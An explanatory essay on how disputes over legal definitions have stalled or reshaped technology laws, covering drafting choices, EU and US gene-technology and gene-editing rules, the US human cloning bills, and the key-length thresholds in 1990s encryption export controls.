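# How Disputes over Definitions Have Stalled or Reshaped Technology Legislation

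## What a legal definition does and how it can decide a bill's fate

To regulate a technology, a government has to define it in law. Legal definitions are the clauses of a statute that fix the meaning of its main terms. Lawmakers have disputed them in bills on gene technology, encryption, cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these bills never passed, and others passed only after their sponsors changed what the bills covered. In a few cases, after a bill passed, a legislature repealed or replaced the definition, or a court struck it down.

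Definitions matter this much because courts hold legislatures to the words they chose. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation*, a guide from the research arm of the US Congress, illustrates this with *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, a 2018 Supreme Court case. The Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, forbids employers to retaliate against whistleblowers. It defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about securities violations "to the Commission", the federal securities regulator. Somers had reported his suspicions only to senior management. That made him a whistleblower in everyday speech, and the appeals court declined to apply the narrow definition to his claim. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Act's protection did not cover him because he had not reported to the Commission.

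When Congress leaves a term undefined, judges look for its ordinary meaning, often in a dictionary. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2018), the Supreme Court used old dictionaries to decide that service advisers at a car dealership are "salesmen" who service automobiles, a group that federal labour law exempts from overtime pay.

### One clause and one changed word

Suppose that a legislature worried about injuries to pedestrians passes this invented clause:

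> The owner of a delivery robot must register it with the Transport Agency. "Delivery robot" means a driverless machine built to carry goods on a public pavement, other than a machine that a hospital owns.

The clause puts a duty on owners, exempts hospitals, and gives the Transport Agency power over only these machines. Replacing "built" with "used" could change which machines the clause covers.

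Under "built", a courier firm has to register a robot that is still in its crate. So does the manufacturer, which owns its unsold stock, and a museum that bought an old courier robot to guide visitors. A café owner who sends sandwiches across the street on top of a floor-cleaning robot does not have to register it, because it was not built for deliveries. Under "used", the café owner has to register, but the crated robot, the unsold stock and the museum's robot are no longer covered. The hospital does not have to register under either word. With "used", the agency's inspectors have a reason to visit cafés but no longer have one to visit the factory. The manufacturer can no longer tell from its blueprints whether a machine falls under the law, because that depends on what each buyer does with it.

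Even the verb in a definition can affect what a law covers. *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), from the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, which drafts bills for the US House of Representatives, explains that "means" closes a definition and "includes" leaves it open. If the clause reads "'Delivery robot' includes a driverless machine built to carry goods", a court may add machines that the legislature never listed.

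### Six kinds of definition

Swapping "built" for "used" changed the kind of definition as well as its reach. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) sorts definitions of AI by how a system is made, what it is used for and what it can do. Legislatures also define the regulated object (the thing, activity or person that the duties apply to) by its finished properties, by a measured quantity, or by the company behind it. The table applies all six kinds of definition to the robot law, which is meant to protect pedestrians.

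| Kind of definition | Ground for coverage | Version for the robot law | Covers needlessly | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process-based | The method of making it | Steering software that learned by trial and error | A toy with the same kind of software | A heavy robot that follows hand-written rules |
| Product-based | The properties it ends up with | No soft bumper | A bare-framed robot that never leaves a warehouse | A fast, heavy robot with a thin bumper |
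| Technical quantity | A number above a threshold | Heavier than 30 kg | A 31 kg robot that crawls | A 29 kg robot that races |
| Capability-based | What it can do | Able to exceed 10 km/h | A fast robot on a fenced test track | A slow robot that topples off kerbs |
| Use-based | Its purpose | Used to carry goods on a pavement | A shoebox-sized robot that carries letters | A security robot on patrol |
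| Entity-based | The company's size or role | Any robot of a firm that owns over 1,000 | That firm's smallest machines | A small firm's largest machines |

In AI law the usual technical quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024, combined it with training cost. Such quantities can be used to set thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, describes a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and puts heavier scrutiny on whoever exceeds it. For example, US banks with $250 billion or more in assets get extra supervision. The weakness of thresholds is that most risks rise gradually, while the legal treatment changes abruptly at the cutoff, as it does between the 29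 kg and 31 kg robots.

These kinds of definition also differ in when they can be applied. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test what a model does only once it exists and count its users only after release. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a legislature can hardly require a company to handle training data carefully if the company learns only after release that the law applies to it.

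### Why definitions cover too much or too little

The last two columns of the table show the two standard faults in a definition. An over-inclusive definition covers things that do not carry the risk the law is meant to reduce, and an under-inclusive one misses things that do. A definition can have both faults, as every one in the table does.

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, a study of why law struggles with technological change, explains the problem with a stock example from legal philosophy, a rule against vehicles in the park. The rule might be meant to keep the park quiet and its air clean. It would needlessly ban a silent "bubble car" that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, and it may not cover a noisy hover car that flies above the park. Rules like this fit their purposes imperfectly from the start, and lawmakers usually accept this deliberately, because a crude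 rule is easier to understand and enforce or because a compromise required it. New technology then upsets that bargain, even though nobody meant to reopen it.

Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, but wrote it around the digital tapes of the day. Copying then moved to the internet, which the act did not cover.

An obvious remedy is to write the law's purpose into it instead of naming a technology. Bennett Moses considers increasingly general rules, starting with a requirement that every car have anti-lock brakes. Requiring a certain stopping distance is fairer because any braking system could qualify, but it would still penalise a future car with poor brakes even if it could not hurt anyone it hit. Only something like a duty to act so as to preserve human life would suit every future invention, and car makers could not work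 out from that what to build.

The term "AI" is itself hard to define in law. Schuett argues that a legal definition should avoid over-inclusion and under-inclusion, and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. The first two requirements come from higher law, since EU legislation must be proportionate to its aims and must also achieve them. In Schuett's scoring, existing definitions of "AI" fail the first three requirements and clearly pass only on flexibility. Definitions by technique, application or capability do better. All three pass on precision but fail on under-inclusion, and only definitions by application avoid over-inclusion. Schuett concedes that these scores are one scholar's judgement. The good marks for capabilities also rely on easy cases, such as whether a machine can move physical objects, and it is much harder to establish whether a chatbot could help somebody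 build a weapon.

Schuett proposes combining several elements, as in a law on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (training on labelled examples). Each condition added with "and" excludes cases that need no regulation, but it can also exclude cases that do. This law, for example, would not cover police software that matches faces by another method. Conditions joined with "or" make a law cover more cases, so the drafter must choose between risking too narrow a law and too broad a one.

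*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, goes further and argues that legislatures should mostly stop writing statutes for particular technologies. It says such statutes protect established companies, discourage experiment and become brittle, while the common law, the general rules that judges have built up case by case, already has the necessary tools. This would free legislatures from defining a technology, but judges would still have to, as Schuett replies to a similar proposal. A dispute that Bennett Moses recounts supports this point. Tennessee's courts had no statute to guide them when a divorcing couple fought over their frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave them to the wife, the appeals court ordered joint control, and the state's supreme court then held that they were neither persons nor property.

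### Where opponents can attack a definition

A bill usually goes first to a legislative committee, whose members can amend its definitions line by line and where the sponsor may accept a narrower scope in exchange for votes. The full chamber can then amend the definitions again or vote the bill down. In the US Senate, most bills also need sixty of the hundred senators to support cloture, a motion to end debate. Forty-one senators who dislike a definition can therefore stop a bill that a majority supports, and the record may show only a failed procedural motion.

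A president or governor can veto a bill the legislature has passed, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote to override the president, according to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel. Veto messages are useful to historians because they explain why a bill was rejected. In parliaments on the British model, a bill can also fail without a stated reason, because prorogation ends the session and unfinished government bills generally lapse with it. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which left its central term to later regulations, lapsed this way in January 2025.

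In the European Union, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have to agree on one text. Their negotiators do much of this in closed meetings with the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, so a definition can change with little public record of who changed it.

Disputes over a definition can continue after a bill passes. Legislatures often leave an agency or minister to fill in part of a definition by rule, which gives companies that lost in the legislature another chance to influence it. Courts may then interpret the result. The Congressional Research Service warns that committees, legislators on the floor, agencies and judges may read a provision differently from its drafter. In 2002 the US Supreme Court read the definition of "disability" in the Americans with Disabilities Act as a demanding standard that few people would meet.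 Congress rejected that reading in 2008 and added instructions on how to interpret the word.

### Four checks on whether the definition decided the outcome

A bill can fail at any of these points for reasons unrelated to its wording, so loud complaints about a definition are weak evidence that the definition caused the failure. Four checks give a better indication of whether it did.

1. Did the text change? Successive versions of a bill show whether anybody with votes cared enough to rewrite the definition. An unchanged text is weaker evidence the other way, since a bill may stall precisely because its sponsors refused to amend it.
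2. Did those who decided give the definition as their reason? Veto messages, committee reports, court opinions and speeches by members who switched sides all count. A trade association's complaint counts only if the people with the power to decide took it up.
3. Was another cause sufficient? A prorogation, an election or a fight over penalties may have been enough to kill the bill whatever its definition.
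4. Did a later bill pass once the definition changed? This is the strongest evidence of the four, though it weakens if the sponsors also softened the duties or a new government had taken office.

The disability case meets the test fairly well. The Court based its narrow reading partly on the words of the definition, and Congress later changed the text. The Court also reasoned that the number of disabled Americans Congress had cited seemed too low for a broad meaning. But the 2008 amendments were written to reject the narrow reading, and courts have since treated it as superseded.

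### The view that definitions stand in for policy

Many observers of these fights would say that the checks are aimed at the wrong thing, because people who argue about a definition are really arguing about whether to regulate, whom to burden or which agency should be in charge.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how the choice between regulating AI models and regulating their uses affects who does the work of compliance. Rules on models put that work on developers, while rules on uses put it first on the businesses that adopt AI, although developers still bear some of the cost through lower demand. A company can therefore protect its budget by arguing about a law's scope. Lawmakers also use vague terms to sidestep their disagreements, as Bennett Moses observes, which leaves agencies and courts to resolve them. The US Office of the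 Federal Register, which publishes federal regulations, tells agencies not to hide a substantive rule inside a definition because readers can easily miss it.

A bill's headline term may not determine what the bill covers. In a revised version of the paper, Schuett examined the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law and called its use of the term AI an "empty shell". The proposal's scope came from two annexes, one listing techniques and the other high-risk applications.

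Still, any definition distributes burdens, so finding a policy interest behind a dispute does little to show whether the dispute is over drafting or policy. The two sides' reactions to particular cases show which it is. If the sponsors of the park rule say they never meant to ban a bubble car, the fault is in the drafting and better wording can fix it. If they want it banned too, they and their opponents disagree about what the park should allow, and no wording will satisfy both.

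Opponents' behaviour after a redraft also helps show whether they objected to the definition or to the bill itself. Those who had a real problem with the scope tend to drop their objection when the sponsors fix it, while those who wanted no law at all move on to the penalties or the start date. When agencies or committees compete for jurisdiction, each favours the wording that gives it control, so the transport department defines a robot as a "vehicle" and the consumer regulator defines it as an "appliance". The evidence that a definition decided a bill's fate is strongest where the same legislature, under the same lobbying, passes the bill after its sponsors have changed only the clause on scope.

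## Defining by method or by result: gene technology and cloning

Legislators can regulate an organism according to how it was made or what it is. The US Congress first faced this choice over recombinant DNA, which is made in a laboratory by joining DNA from different sources. Biologists learned to do this in the early 1970s and soon expressed concern publicly that they might accidentally create a new pathogen. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued safety guidelines. These bound researchers who took federal grants, but drug companies could ignore them.

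Several members of Congress tried to close that gap in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, S. 1217, would have created a national commission to oversee the work. Representative Paul Rogers's bill, H.R. 7897, would have given the job to the health department. Both bills regulated work with recombinant DNA, whichever gene a researcher moved. This process-based definition had the usual faults, covering a harmless gene spliced into a harmless bacterium but missing a dangerous microbe cultured from a sick patient.

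The scientific case for the definition then weakened. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of gene splicing, reported in 1977 that living bacteria could join foreign pieces of DNA using the same cutting enzyme as laboratories. Cohen argued that the technique repeated a natural process, in which case its use was a poor sign of danger. Critics replied that Cohen had set up the conditions artificially. Kennedy nevertheless withdrew support for S. 1217 that autumn, citing the new evidence. A narrower House bill in 1978 would have applied the NIH guidelines to companies for two years, but it never reached a floor vote.

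By the checks in the previous section, the definition was at most a contributing cause of this stall. A decisive senator gave the science as a reason, but universities were also lobbying hard against a new commission, and they wanted federal law to override the rules that towns such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, had begun to write. Companies promised to follow the guidelines voluntarily. No later Congress passed a redrafted version, so the best evidence of the definition's role is missing. The idea behind Cohen's argument survived in the NIH's revised guidelines of December 1978, which exempted certain combinations of DNA from species that already exchange genes in nature.

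### The product-based framework of 1986

The White House settled the matter under existing laws. Its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, published in June 1986, divided the products of gene splicing among three agencies. The Food and Drug Administration took food and medicines, the Environmental Protection Agency took pesticides and some microbes, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) took organisms that might harm plants. How closely an agency examined a product was meant to depend on the product's characteristics rather than the technique used to make it.

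The USDA's 1987 rule mixed the two approaches. It covered a genetically engineered organism if the organism, the donor of the DNA or the carrier used to insert it belonged to a listed group of plant pests. Most early engineered crops met this second condition incidentally, because developers used *Agrobacterium*, a plant-infecting bacterium, to deliver the genes.

Developers then found other ways to deliver genes. Scotts, a lawn-care company, made a weedkiller-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass by shooting DNA into plant cells, using no sequences from plant pests, and the USDA concluded in 2011 that it had no authority over the grass. In 2016 it reached the same conclusion about a mushroom that a Pennsylvania State University scientist had edited to brown more slowly. The status of each organism depended on how it was made rather than on its risk, although the framework was supposed to disregard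 the method.

### How the EU definition worked, step by step

The European Union explicitly defines genetically modified organisms (GMOs) by the method used to make them. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) requires a risk assessment and official consent before anyone releases a GMO into the environment or sells one. Three of its provisions determine whether a plant is covered.

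Article 2(2) defines a GMO as an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has been altered in a way that mating or natural recombination would not produce. An annex lists techniques that count as genetic modification, including gene splicing and the direct injection of DNA. The words "inter alia" leave that list open. The annex also has a closed list of three entries that do not count, one of which is in vitro fertilisation. Article 3(1) then exempts organisms made by techniques in another annex, including mutagenesis.

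Mutagenesis means causing mutations on purpose. Plant breeders have done it for most of a century by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, growing thousands of them and keeping the few useful mutants. Golden Promise, a barley long popular with whisky distillers, was produced with gamma rays. The drafters explained the exemption in recital 17 of the directive's preamble, writing that the directive should not apply to techniques that breeders and others had long used in various applications and that had "a long safety record".

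After 2001, and especially after the gene-editing tool CRISPR appeared in 2012, laboratories learned to cause a chosen mutation at a chosen place in the genome, which is also mutagenesis in the ordinary sense. A French farmers' union, Confédération paysanne, and eight associations wanted France to treat weedkiller-tolerant rapeseed made by mutagenesis as a GMO, and the French Council of State referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

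In case C-528/16, *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that organisms produced by mutagenesis are GMOs because the technique alters genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally. The annex of modifying techniques does not name mutagenesis, but its list is open, and the exempting annex itself calls mutagenesis a technique of "genetic modification". The Court said that exceptions must be read strictly and that the word "mutagenesis" alone did not settle which methods the legislature meant to exempt. It therefore relied on recital 17 and the precautionary principle. It reasoned that the new methods might carry risks similar to those of inserting a foreign gene and could produce varieties much faster than older methods. Only methods with a long safety record kept the exemption.

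The ruling is hard to fault as legal interpretation, since the legislature had written down its reason for the exemption and gene editing did not fit it. But it limited the exemption to techniques established by a certain date. The law therefore covered a plant with one deliberate mutation but not a barley with dozens of random, unexamined ones. The ruling also made a GMO of an edited cabbage that Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist, had grown. "It's still the same plant", he told a reporter, according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2018).

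The ruling was also hard for inspectors to apply. If an edited plant and a conventionally bred one have identical DNA, no laboratory test can tell them apart, so inspectors have to rely on the breeder's records or honesty. The scope of the exemption also needed more litigation. The same French groups went back to the Court in Luxembourg over older mutagenesis methods applied to plant cells in a dish, and the Court ruled in 2023 that these could keep the exemption.

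The method was at least easy to check when the directive was written, because a laboratory can generally detect a gene from another species. The weakness appeared only when scientists developed a method that left no detectable trace. The EU's AI Act also began as a draft that defined AI by a list of techniques.

### The repair

The legislature took almost eight years to undo the effect of the ruling. In November 2019 the member states asked the European Commission for a study, which concluded in April 2021 that the GMO rules did not suit plants from some of the newer methods. The Commission proposed a regulation in July 2023. Parliament and the Council reached agreement on 3 December 2025, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1388 followed on 17 June 2026. According to the Commission, it applies from 17 July 2028, ten years after the judgment. Until then, the law still fully treats edited plants as GMOs.

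The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) keeps a process-based definition to decide which plants it covers, then adds a product-based definition for those plants. It covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at chosen places, or by cisgenesis, which inserts genetic material that breeders could already have brought in by crossing, including crosses that need laboratory help. The regulation calls this material the gene pool for conventional breeding. Plants with a gene from outside that pool, such as one from a bacterium, stay under the 2001 directive, as do edited animals and microbes.

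Plants that get through the entrance fall into two categories. Category 1 plants count as equivalent to conventional ones and escape the GMO rules, although their seed must carry an "NGT-1" label (for "new genomic technique") and organic farmers may not use them. Category 2 plants still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and GMO labelling, and member states may ban their cultivation. To reach category 1, a plant has to meet all of these conditions:

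- Each change made by targeted mutagenesis must be either a replacement or insertion of at most 20 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) or a deletion of any length.
- No protein-coding sequence, the part of a gene that spells out a protein, may contain more than three such changes. Changes in regulatory stretches do not count towards the three.
- DNA added by cisgenesis must exist as a continuous sequence in the gene pool. It must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes, unless the resulting combination already occurs in the pool.
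- The plant may carry at most 20 changes per monoploid genome, meaning per single set of chromosomes. A tomato has two sets, which allows 40 changes. Bread wheat has six, which allows 120.
- The developer must not have intended the changes to confer tolerance to herbicides or production of a known insecticidal substance.

Suppose a breeder makes three edits to a tomato. She deletes 300 nucleotides from the coding sequence of a gene that softens the fruit, and replaces four nucleotides in the regulatory region of a sugar gene. She also inserts a 3,000-nucleotide mildew-resistance gene, taken from a wild tomato that crosses with the crop, between two existing genes.

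This tomato is in category 1, though some small alterations to the plant would change that. The deletion can be any length, and the replacement is well under the limit of 20 nucleotides. The resistance gene can also be any length, because the whole sequence already exists in a plant that breeders can cross with tomatoes and it does not interrupt another gene. The softening gene's coding sequence has one change where three are permitted, and the whole plant has three where 40 are permitted. Firmness, sweetness and mildew resistance are not on the list of excluded traits.

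| Alteration to the tomato | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| She inserts 25 made-up nucleotides | Category 2 | Longer than 20 and absent from the gene pool |
| She makes four separate edits in the coding sequence of the softening gene | Category 2 | More than three in one sequence |
| The wild gene lands inside another gene | Category 2, unless that combination already occurs in the gene pool | It interrupts a gene |
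| The resistance gene comes from a bacterium | Outside the regulation, under the 2001 directive | The gene is from outside the gene pool |
| She also changes one nucleotide to make the plant survive a weedkiller | Category 2 | Excluded trait |

### Where the numbers came from

The European Commission's *Rationale for the equivalence criteria in Annex I* (2023) explains the thresholds through a review of 90 scientific papers on mutations in plants. The limit of 20 nucleotides rests partly on probability. In various crops, a random sequence becomes likely to be unique at about 19 to 21 nucleotides, so a shorter one may well already exist in the genome. The limit of 20 changes per plant is more of a judgement. Radiation and chemicals typically leave 30 to 100 mutations in a surviving plant, which would have supported a higher limit, but the Commission chose a lower one because breeders would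 struggle to combine many specific changes by conventional means.

Both numbers measure whether a breeder could have produced the plant without gene editing, not whether the plant is safe. The Commission wrote that it had not set out to assess the effects of the mutations. It assumed that similar changes carry similar risks whatever technique produced them, which is reasonable for any single change and the opposite of the presumption behind the 2018 ruling. In its *Critique of Annex I of COM proposal July 2023* (2023), ENSSER, a network of scientists critical of the biotechnology industry, called the proposal one-sided and accused the Commission of ignoring critical expertise. The critics are partly right about the threshold. One altered nucleotide can matter more than twenty, so a count of changes is at best a rough stand-in for risk.

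Lawmakers changed the criteria during the negotiations. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2023) had set a flat limit of 20 changes per plant, regardless of the number of chromosome sets. In November 2023, an amendment in the European Parliament's agriculture committee, recorded by the tracking site Parltrack, proposed a limit that reflected the number of sets, and the final text includes such a limit. The final text also added a limit of three changes per coding sequence.

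The regulation lets the Commission adjust the criteria without a new law, but only as far as new evidence shows that nature or conventional breeding can produce more or less than the annex assumes. The Commission must publish a report justifying each amendment, and Parliament or the Council can block the amendment within two months.

### Why two traits stayed out

Equivalence does not explain the exclusion of herbicide-tolerant and insecticidal plants, since a breeder can obtain herbicide tolerance by changing one nucleotide, and such mutants also arise without gene editing. The recitals justify the exclusion on the grounds that herbicide-tolerant crops, which let farmers spray weeds without killing the crop, can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying, and that insecticidal plants may harm pollinators as well as pests.

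The Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2025) describes the bargain that produced the list. Parliament wanted every category 1 plant to meet sustainability criteria. The Council resisted, and the two settled on a short list of forbidden traits, each requiring a scientific justification. Herbicide tolerance was already in both sides' negotiating positions.

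This adds a condition about use to a definition that otherwise concerns DNA. The condition is also under-inclusive by the regulation's own reasoning. According to the recital on herbicides, the harm can arise "regardless of the breeding technique", yet the regulation does not cover a herbicide-tolerant rapeseed made by chemical mutagenesis, an older technique. The French farmers had gone to court over a similar plant. Because the condition depends on the trait the developer intended, the authorities also have to judge purpose, and developers must submit evidence linking each genetic change to its intended trait.

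The definition does not explain the whole delay after 2023. According to the Council's account, the negotiators had settled the criteria of equivalence by the second of four rounds of talks. The dispute over patents took longer. Parliament had asked for a complete ban on patenting these plants, and it gave that up in return for a code of conduct and other safeguards. Agence Europe's *Inter-institutional compromise on new genomic techniques has obtained qualified majority* reports that even then, on 19 December 2025, nine national delegations said they would vote against the deal or abstain. The 2018 ruling is better evidence of the definition's influence than the negotiations are. The regulation's recitals start from that judgment and from the finding that the old rules no longer fitted, and the new text changed precisely what the judgment had exposed.

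### Two definitions in American courts

The USDA tried a similar repair and lost it in court. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) traces the effort to 2004, when the department's plant-health agency, APHIS, announced that it would revisit its rules on engineered organisms. The final rule, issued in May 2020, included an exemption for plants with only one change that conventional breeding could also achieve, such as a deletion, the swap of a single pair of nucleotides, or the addition of a gene from the plant's own gene pool. The exemption used the same idea as the EU's category 1, but with a much lower limit on changes.

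A coalition led by the National Family Farm Coalition sued. In December 2024 Judge James Donato vacated the rule as arbitrary and capricious, the standard American courts use to strike down agency decisions that lack adequate reasons. ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology, reports in *US Court Overturns USDA Ruling on Genetically Engineered Plants* (2024) that the judge found "significant errors" on two points.

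The plaintiffs objected to the exemptions for changes that conventional breeding could achieve, and to the agency's failure to use its power over noxious weeds. The Plant Protection Act, the statute behind the rule, gives the USDA authority over plant pests and over weeds that damage crops or the environment. APHIS, the USDA agency that wrote the rule, had built it around pests. It regulated weeds separately, by listing species, so an engineered plant counted as a noxious weed only if its ordinary counterpart did, according to Hogan Lovells' *Federal district judge vacates key provisions of US Department of Agriculture*. The plaintiffs also objected that the exemptions handed a government decision to private companies.

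At least 99 plants had qualified for the exemptions by then, and the ruling left those decisions in place. For new plants, APHIS restarted its earlier procedures between January and March 2025, including an inquiry service called "Am I Regulated", according to its *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*. The use of plant-pest DNA therefore matters again.

The ruling faulted the USDA's reasons, and the agency may try again with better ones, so the ruling does not show that a definition based on results is unworkable. Europe differs mainly in who wrote the definition. The EU's legislature put the equivalence test in the law itself, whereas the USDA had to defend its test as an interpretation of a statute that mentions neither gene editing nor conventional breeding.

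Congress wrote a test for food labels that combines method and result. Under the National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard of 2016, a food is "bioengineered" if it contains genetic material modified by recombinant DNA techniques in the laboratory, and if conventional breeding could not have produced the modification and it does not occur in nature. Because a food must meet both conditions, the law does not cover many gene-edited foods.

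The litigation centred on the word "contains". Sugar from engineered beets and oil from engineered soybeans are so refined that tests often find no DNA in them. The USDA's 2018 labelling rule excluded such foods from the definition. Natural Grocers, a retail chain, and several advocacy groups sued over this exclusion and over the label's wording, since most shoppers know the term "GMO" but few know "bioengineered". Donato, who also heard this case, rejected most of the claims in 2022 but found the option of disclosing by QR code or text message unlawful. In October 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the word "bioengineered" but held that the USDA could not exempt refined foods merely because tests failed to detect the modified material. Congress had never mentioned the sensitivity of laboratory tests, yet under the USDA's rule it determined the status of a large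 share of the engineered food that Americans eat.

New Zealand faced the problem before Europe did. Its regulator decided that an exemption for older mutagenesis methods covered plants edited with two early techniques, but the High Court overruled it in 2014 because the exemption applied only to the methods it listed. In December 2024 the government introduced a Gene Technology Bill that would exempt edits indistinguishable from the results of conventional breeding. A parliamentary committee reported on the bill in October 2025, but it had not become law by the end of that year.

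### The cloning bills

The American attempt to ban human cloning ended in a more complete deadlock than any of these other disputes. After Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep in 1997, almost every member of Congress said that nobody should clone a baby, but Congress has never passed a law against it.

The difficulty was that one technique serves two purposes. A scientist removes the nucleus from an egg, replaces it with that of a body cell and prompts the egg to divide. After about five days, the egg has become a hollow ball of cells. This might grow into a child with the cell donor's genes if it were transferred to a womb. It could also be kept in a dish to supply stem cells that match a patient, which in 2001 looked like a promising route to new treatments.

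Representative Dave Weldon's 2001 bill, H.R. 2505, defined human cloning by its method, as the transfer of a body cell's nucleus into an egg to produce a living organism "at any stage of development". Creating a cloned embryo would therefore have been a crime even if it was never implanted, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The House voted 249 to 178 against a substitute that would have banned only attempts to start a pregnancy, then passed Weldon's bill by 265 to 162. Senators Sam Brownback and Mary Landrieu sponsored a matching bill in the Senate.

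A rival group that included Senators Dianne Feinstein, Orrin Hatch and Edward Kennedy defined cloning by what was done with the embryo. In their bill, human cloning meant implanting the product of what they called "nuclear transplantation" in a womb. The bill allowed research on that product for up to 14 days. They called the product an "unfertilized blastocyst" and avoided the word "embryo".

Neither side had the sixty votes needed to end debate. In June 2002 the Senate's leaders could not agree on terms for voting on the two bills. The House passed its ban again in February 2003, by 241 to 155, and the Senate again held no vote. An earlier ban had also stalled in the Senate in 1998, when a motion to end debate failed by 54 votes to 42 after scientists and patient groups objected that the ban would stop research.

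The dispute over the definition seems to have mostly reflected a deeper disagreement. This looks like the clearest stall in gene technology because the two sides shared a goal and disagreed about the scope of one term. But both understood exactly which case divided them, a cloned embryo in a dish, and no wording could have satisfied both. Many supporters of the House bill believed that such an embryo was already a human life. They considered the narrower ban worse than none because it would have allowed scientists to create embryos and required their destruction. Their opponents thought it wrong to threaten researchers with prison while patients waited for treatments. The House bill would also have banned importing therapies derived from cloned embryos, which alarmed patient groups. Positions on abortion explain much of the voting but not all of it, since Hatch opposed abortion and supported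 the research.

Agreeing on terms made the disagreement over cloning within President Bush's advisory council on bioethics easier to see but did not reduce it. The council's report of July 2002 gave a chapter to terminology and replaced the slogans with two descriptive phrases, "cloning-to-produce-children" and "cloning-for-biomedical-research". All the members opposed cloning to produce children, but they split on research, with ten favouring a four-year moratorium and seven favouring regulated research.

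Britain banned reproductive cloning quickly once it had settled whether to allow research on cloned embryos. In 2001 its Parliament had already voted to allow such research under licence. That November a judge ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which defined an embryo by reference to fertilisation, a step that cloning skips. The ruling meant that nothing in the act stopped anyone from implanting one. Within three weeks Parliament made it an offence to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation, wording that avoided the need to define cloning. Higher courts later reversed the judge. In 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the 1990 act had covered cloned embryos all along, since its drafters had mentioned fertilisation only because they knew of no other way to make an embryo.

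## Setting a technical threshold: encryption export controls

A drafter can avoid arguing over words such as "mutagenesis" and "embryo" by using a number to define what a rule covers. The United States did this in the 1990s for exports of encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Companies could sell weak encryption abroad fairly freely but needed a licence for strong encryption, and the government measured strength by key length.

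A key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1. If the scrambling method has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try one key after another until the message becomes readable. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 2^56, about 72 quadrillion. That is 65,536 times as many, so a search that takes an hour for a 40-bit key takes about seven and a half years for a 56-bit key on the same machine.

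### Why encryption counted as a munition

For most of the twentieth century, the main users of encryption were armies, spies and diplomats. The US government put it on the Munitions List, which covers military goods that need a State Department licence for export. Encryption was in Category XIII of the list, under the Arms Export Control Act, according to a White House memorandum of November 1996. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, also had an interest in the controls, because it would struggle to read the messages of any government or terrorist group that bought strong American encryption software. Nobody needed permission to use strong encryption inside the United States.

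By the early 1990s ordinary software companies wanted to build encryption into their products. In 1992 they reached a deal with the government, which agreed to clear mass-market programs for export quickly if they used either of two named ciphers with a key of at most 40 bits. Companies then designed products around this limit. Netscape offered its web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad. In 1996 Lotus gave the international edition of its Notes software 64-bit keys, but encrypted 24 of those bits so that the US government could read them. The government therefore had to search only the remaining 40 bits, while anyone else had to search all 64.

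The 40-bit threshold defined dangerous exports both too broadly and too narrowly. It covered browsers that protected foreign shoppers' credit card numbers but missed strong encryption written by programmers outside the United States.

### How the threshold moved

*Executive Order 13026* (Clinton, 1996) and its accompanying memorandum moved civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which licenses goods with both civilian and military uses. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) kept on the Munitions List only encryption items designed or adapted for military applications. Civilian encryption was to return to the list if Congress passed a new export statute that could not sustain adequate controls.

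The Commerce Department's export office raised the limit on the same day. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to developing "key recovery", a system in which someone holds a spare key that police can obtain. (Later laws on access to encrypted messages pursued the same aim by other means.)

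Meanwhile, volunteers and activists were showing how quickly they could search these keys. RSA Data Security, a company that wanted looser controls, offered prizes for breaking encrypted messages.

| Date | Export rules | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Quick clearance for 40-bit mass-market software | |
| August 1995 | | A French researcher breaks a 40-bit key in eight days |
| December 1996 | 56 bits allowed for two years, with a key-recovery commitment | |
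| January 1997 | | A Berkeley student breaks a 40-bit key in three and a half hours |
| June 1997 | | Volunteers break a 56-bit key 140 days after the contest opens |
| July 1998 | | A purpose-built machine breaks a 56-bit key in 56 hours |
| December 1998 | 56 bits allowed without key recovery; 64 bits agreed internationally for mass-market products | |
| January 1999 | | The same machine and about 100,000 computers break a 56-bit key in 22 hours |
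| January 2000 | Most retail products allowed at any key length | |

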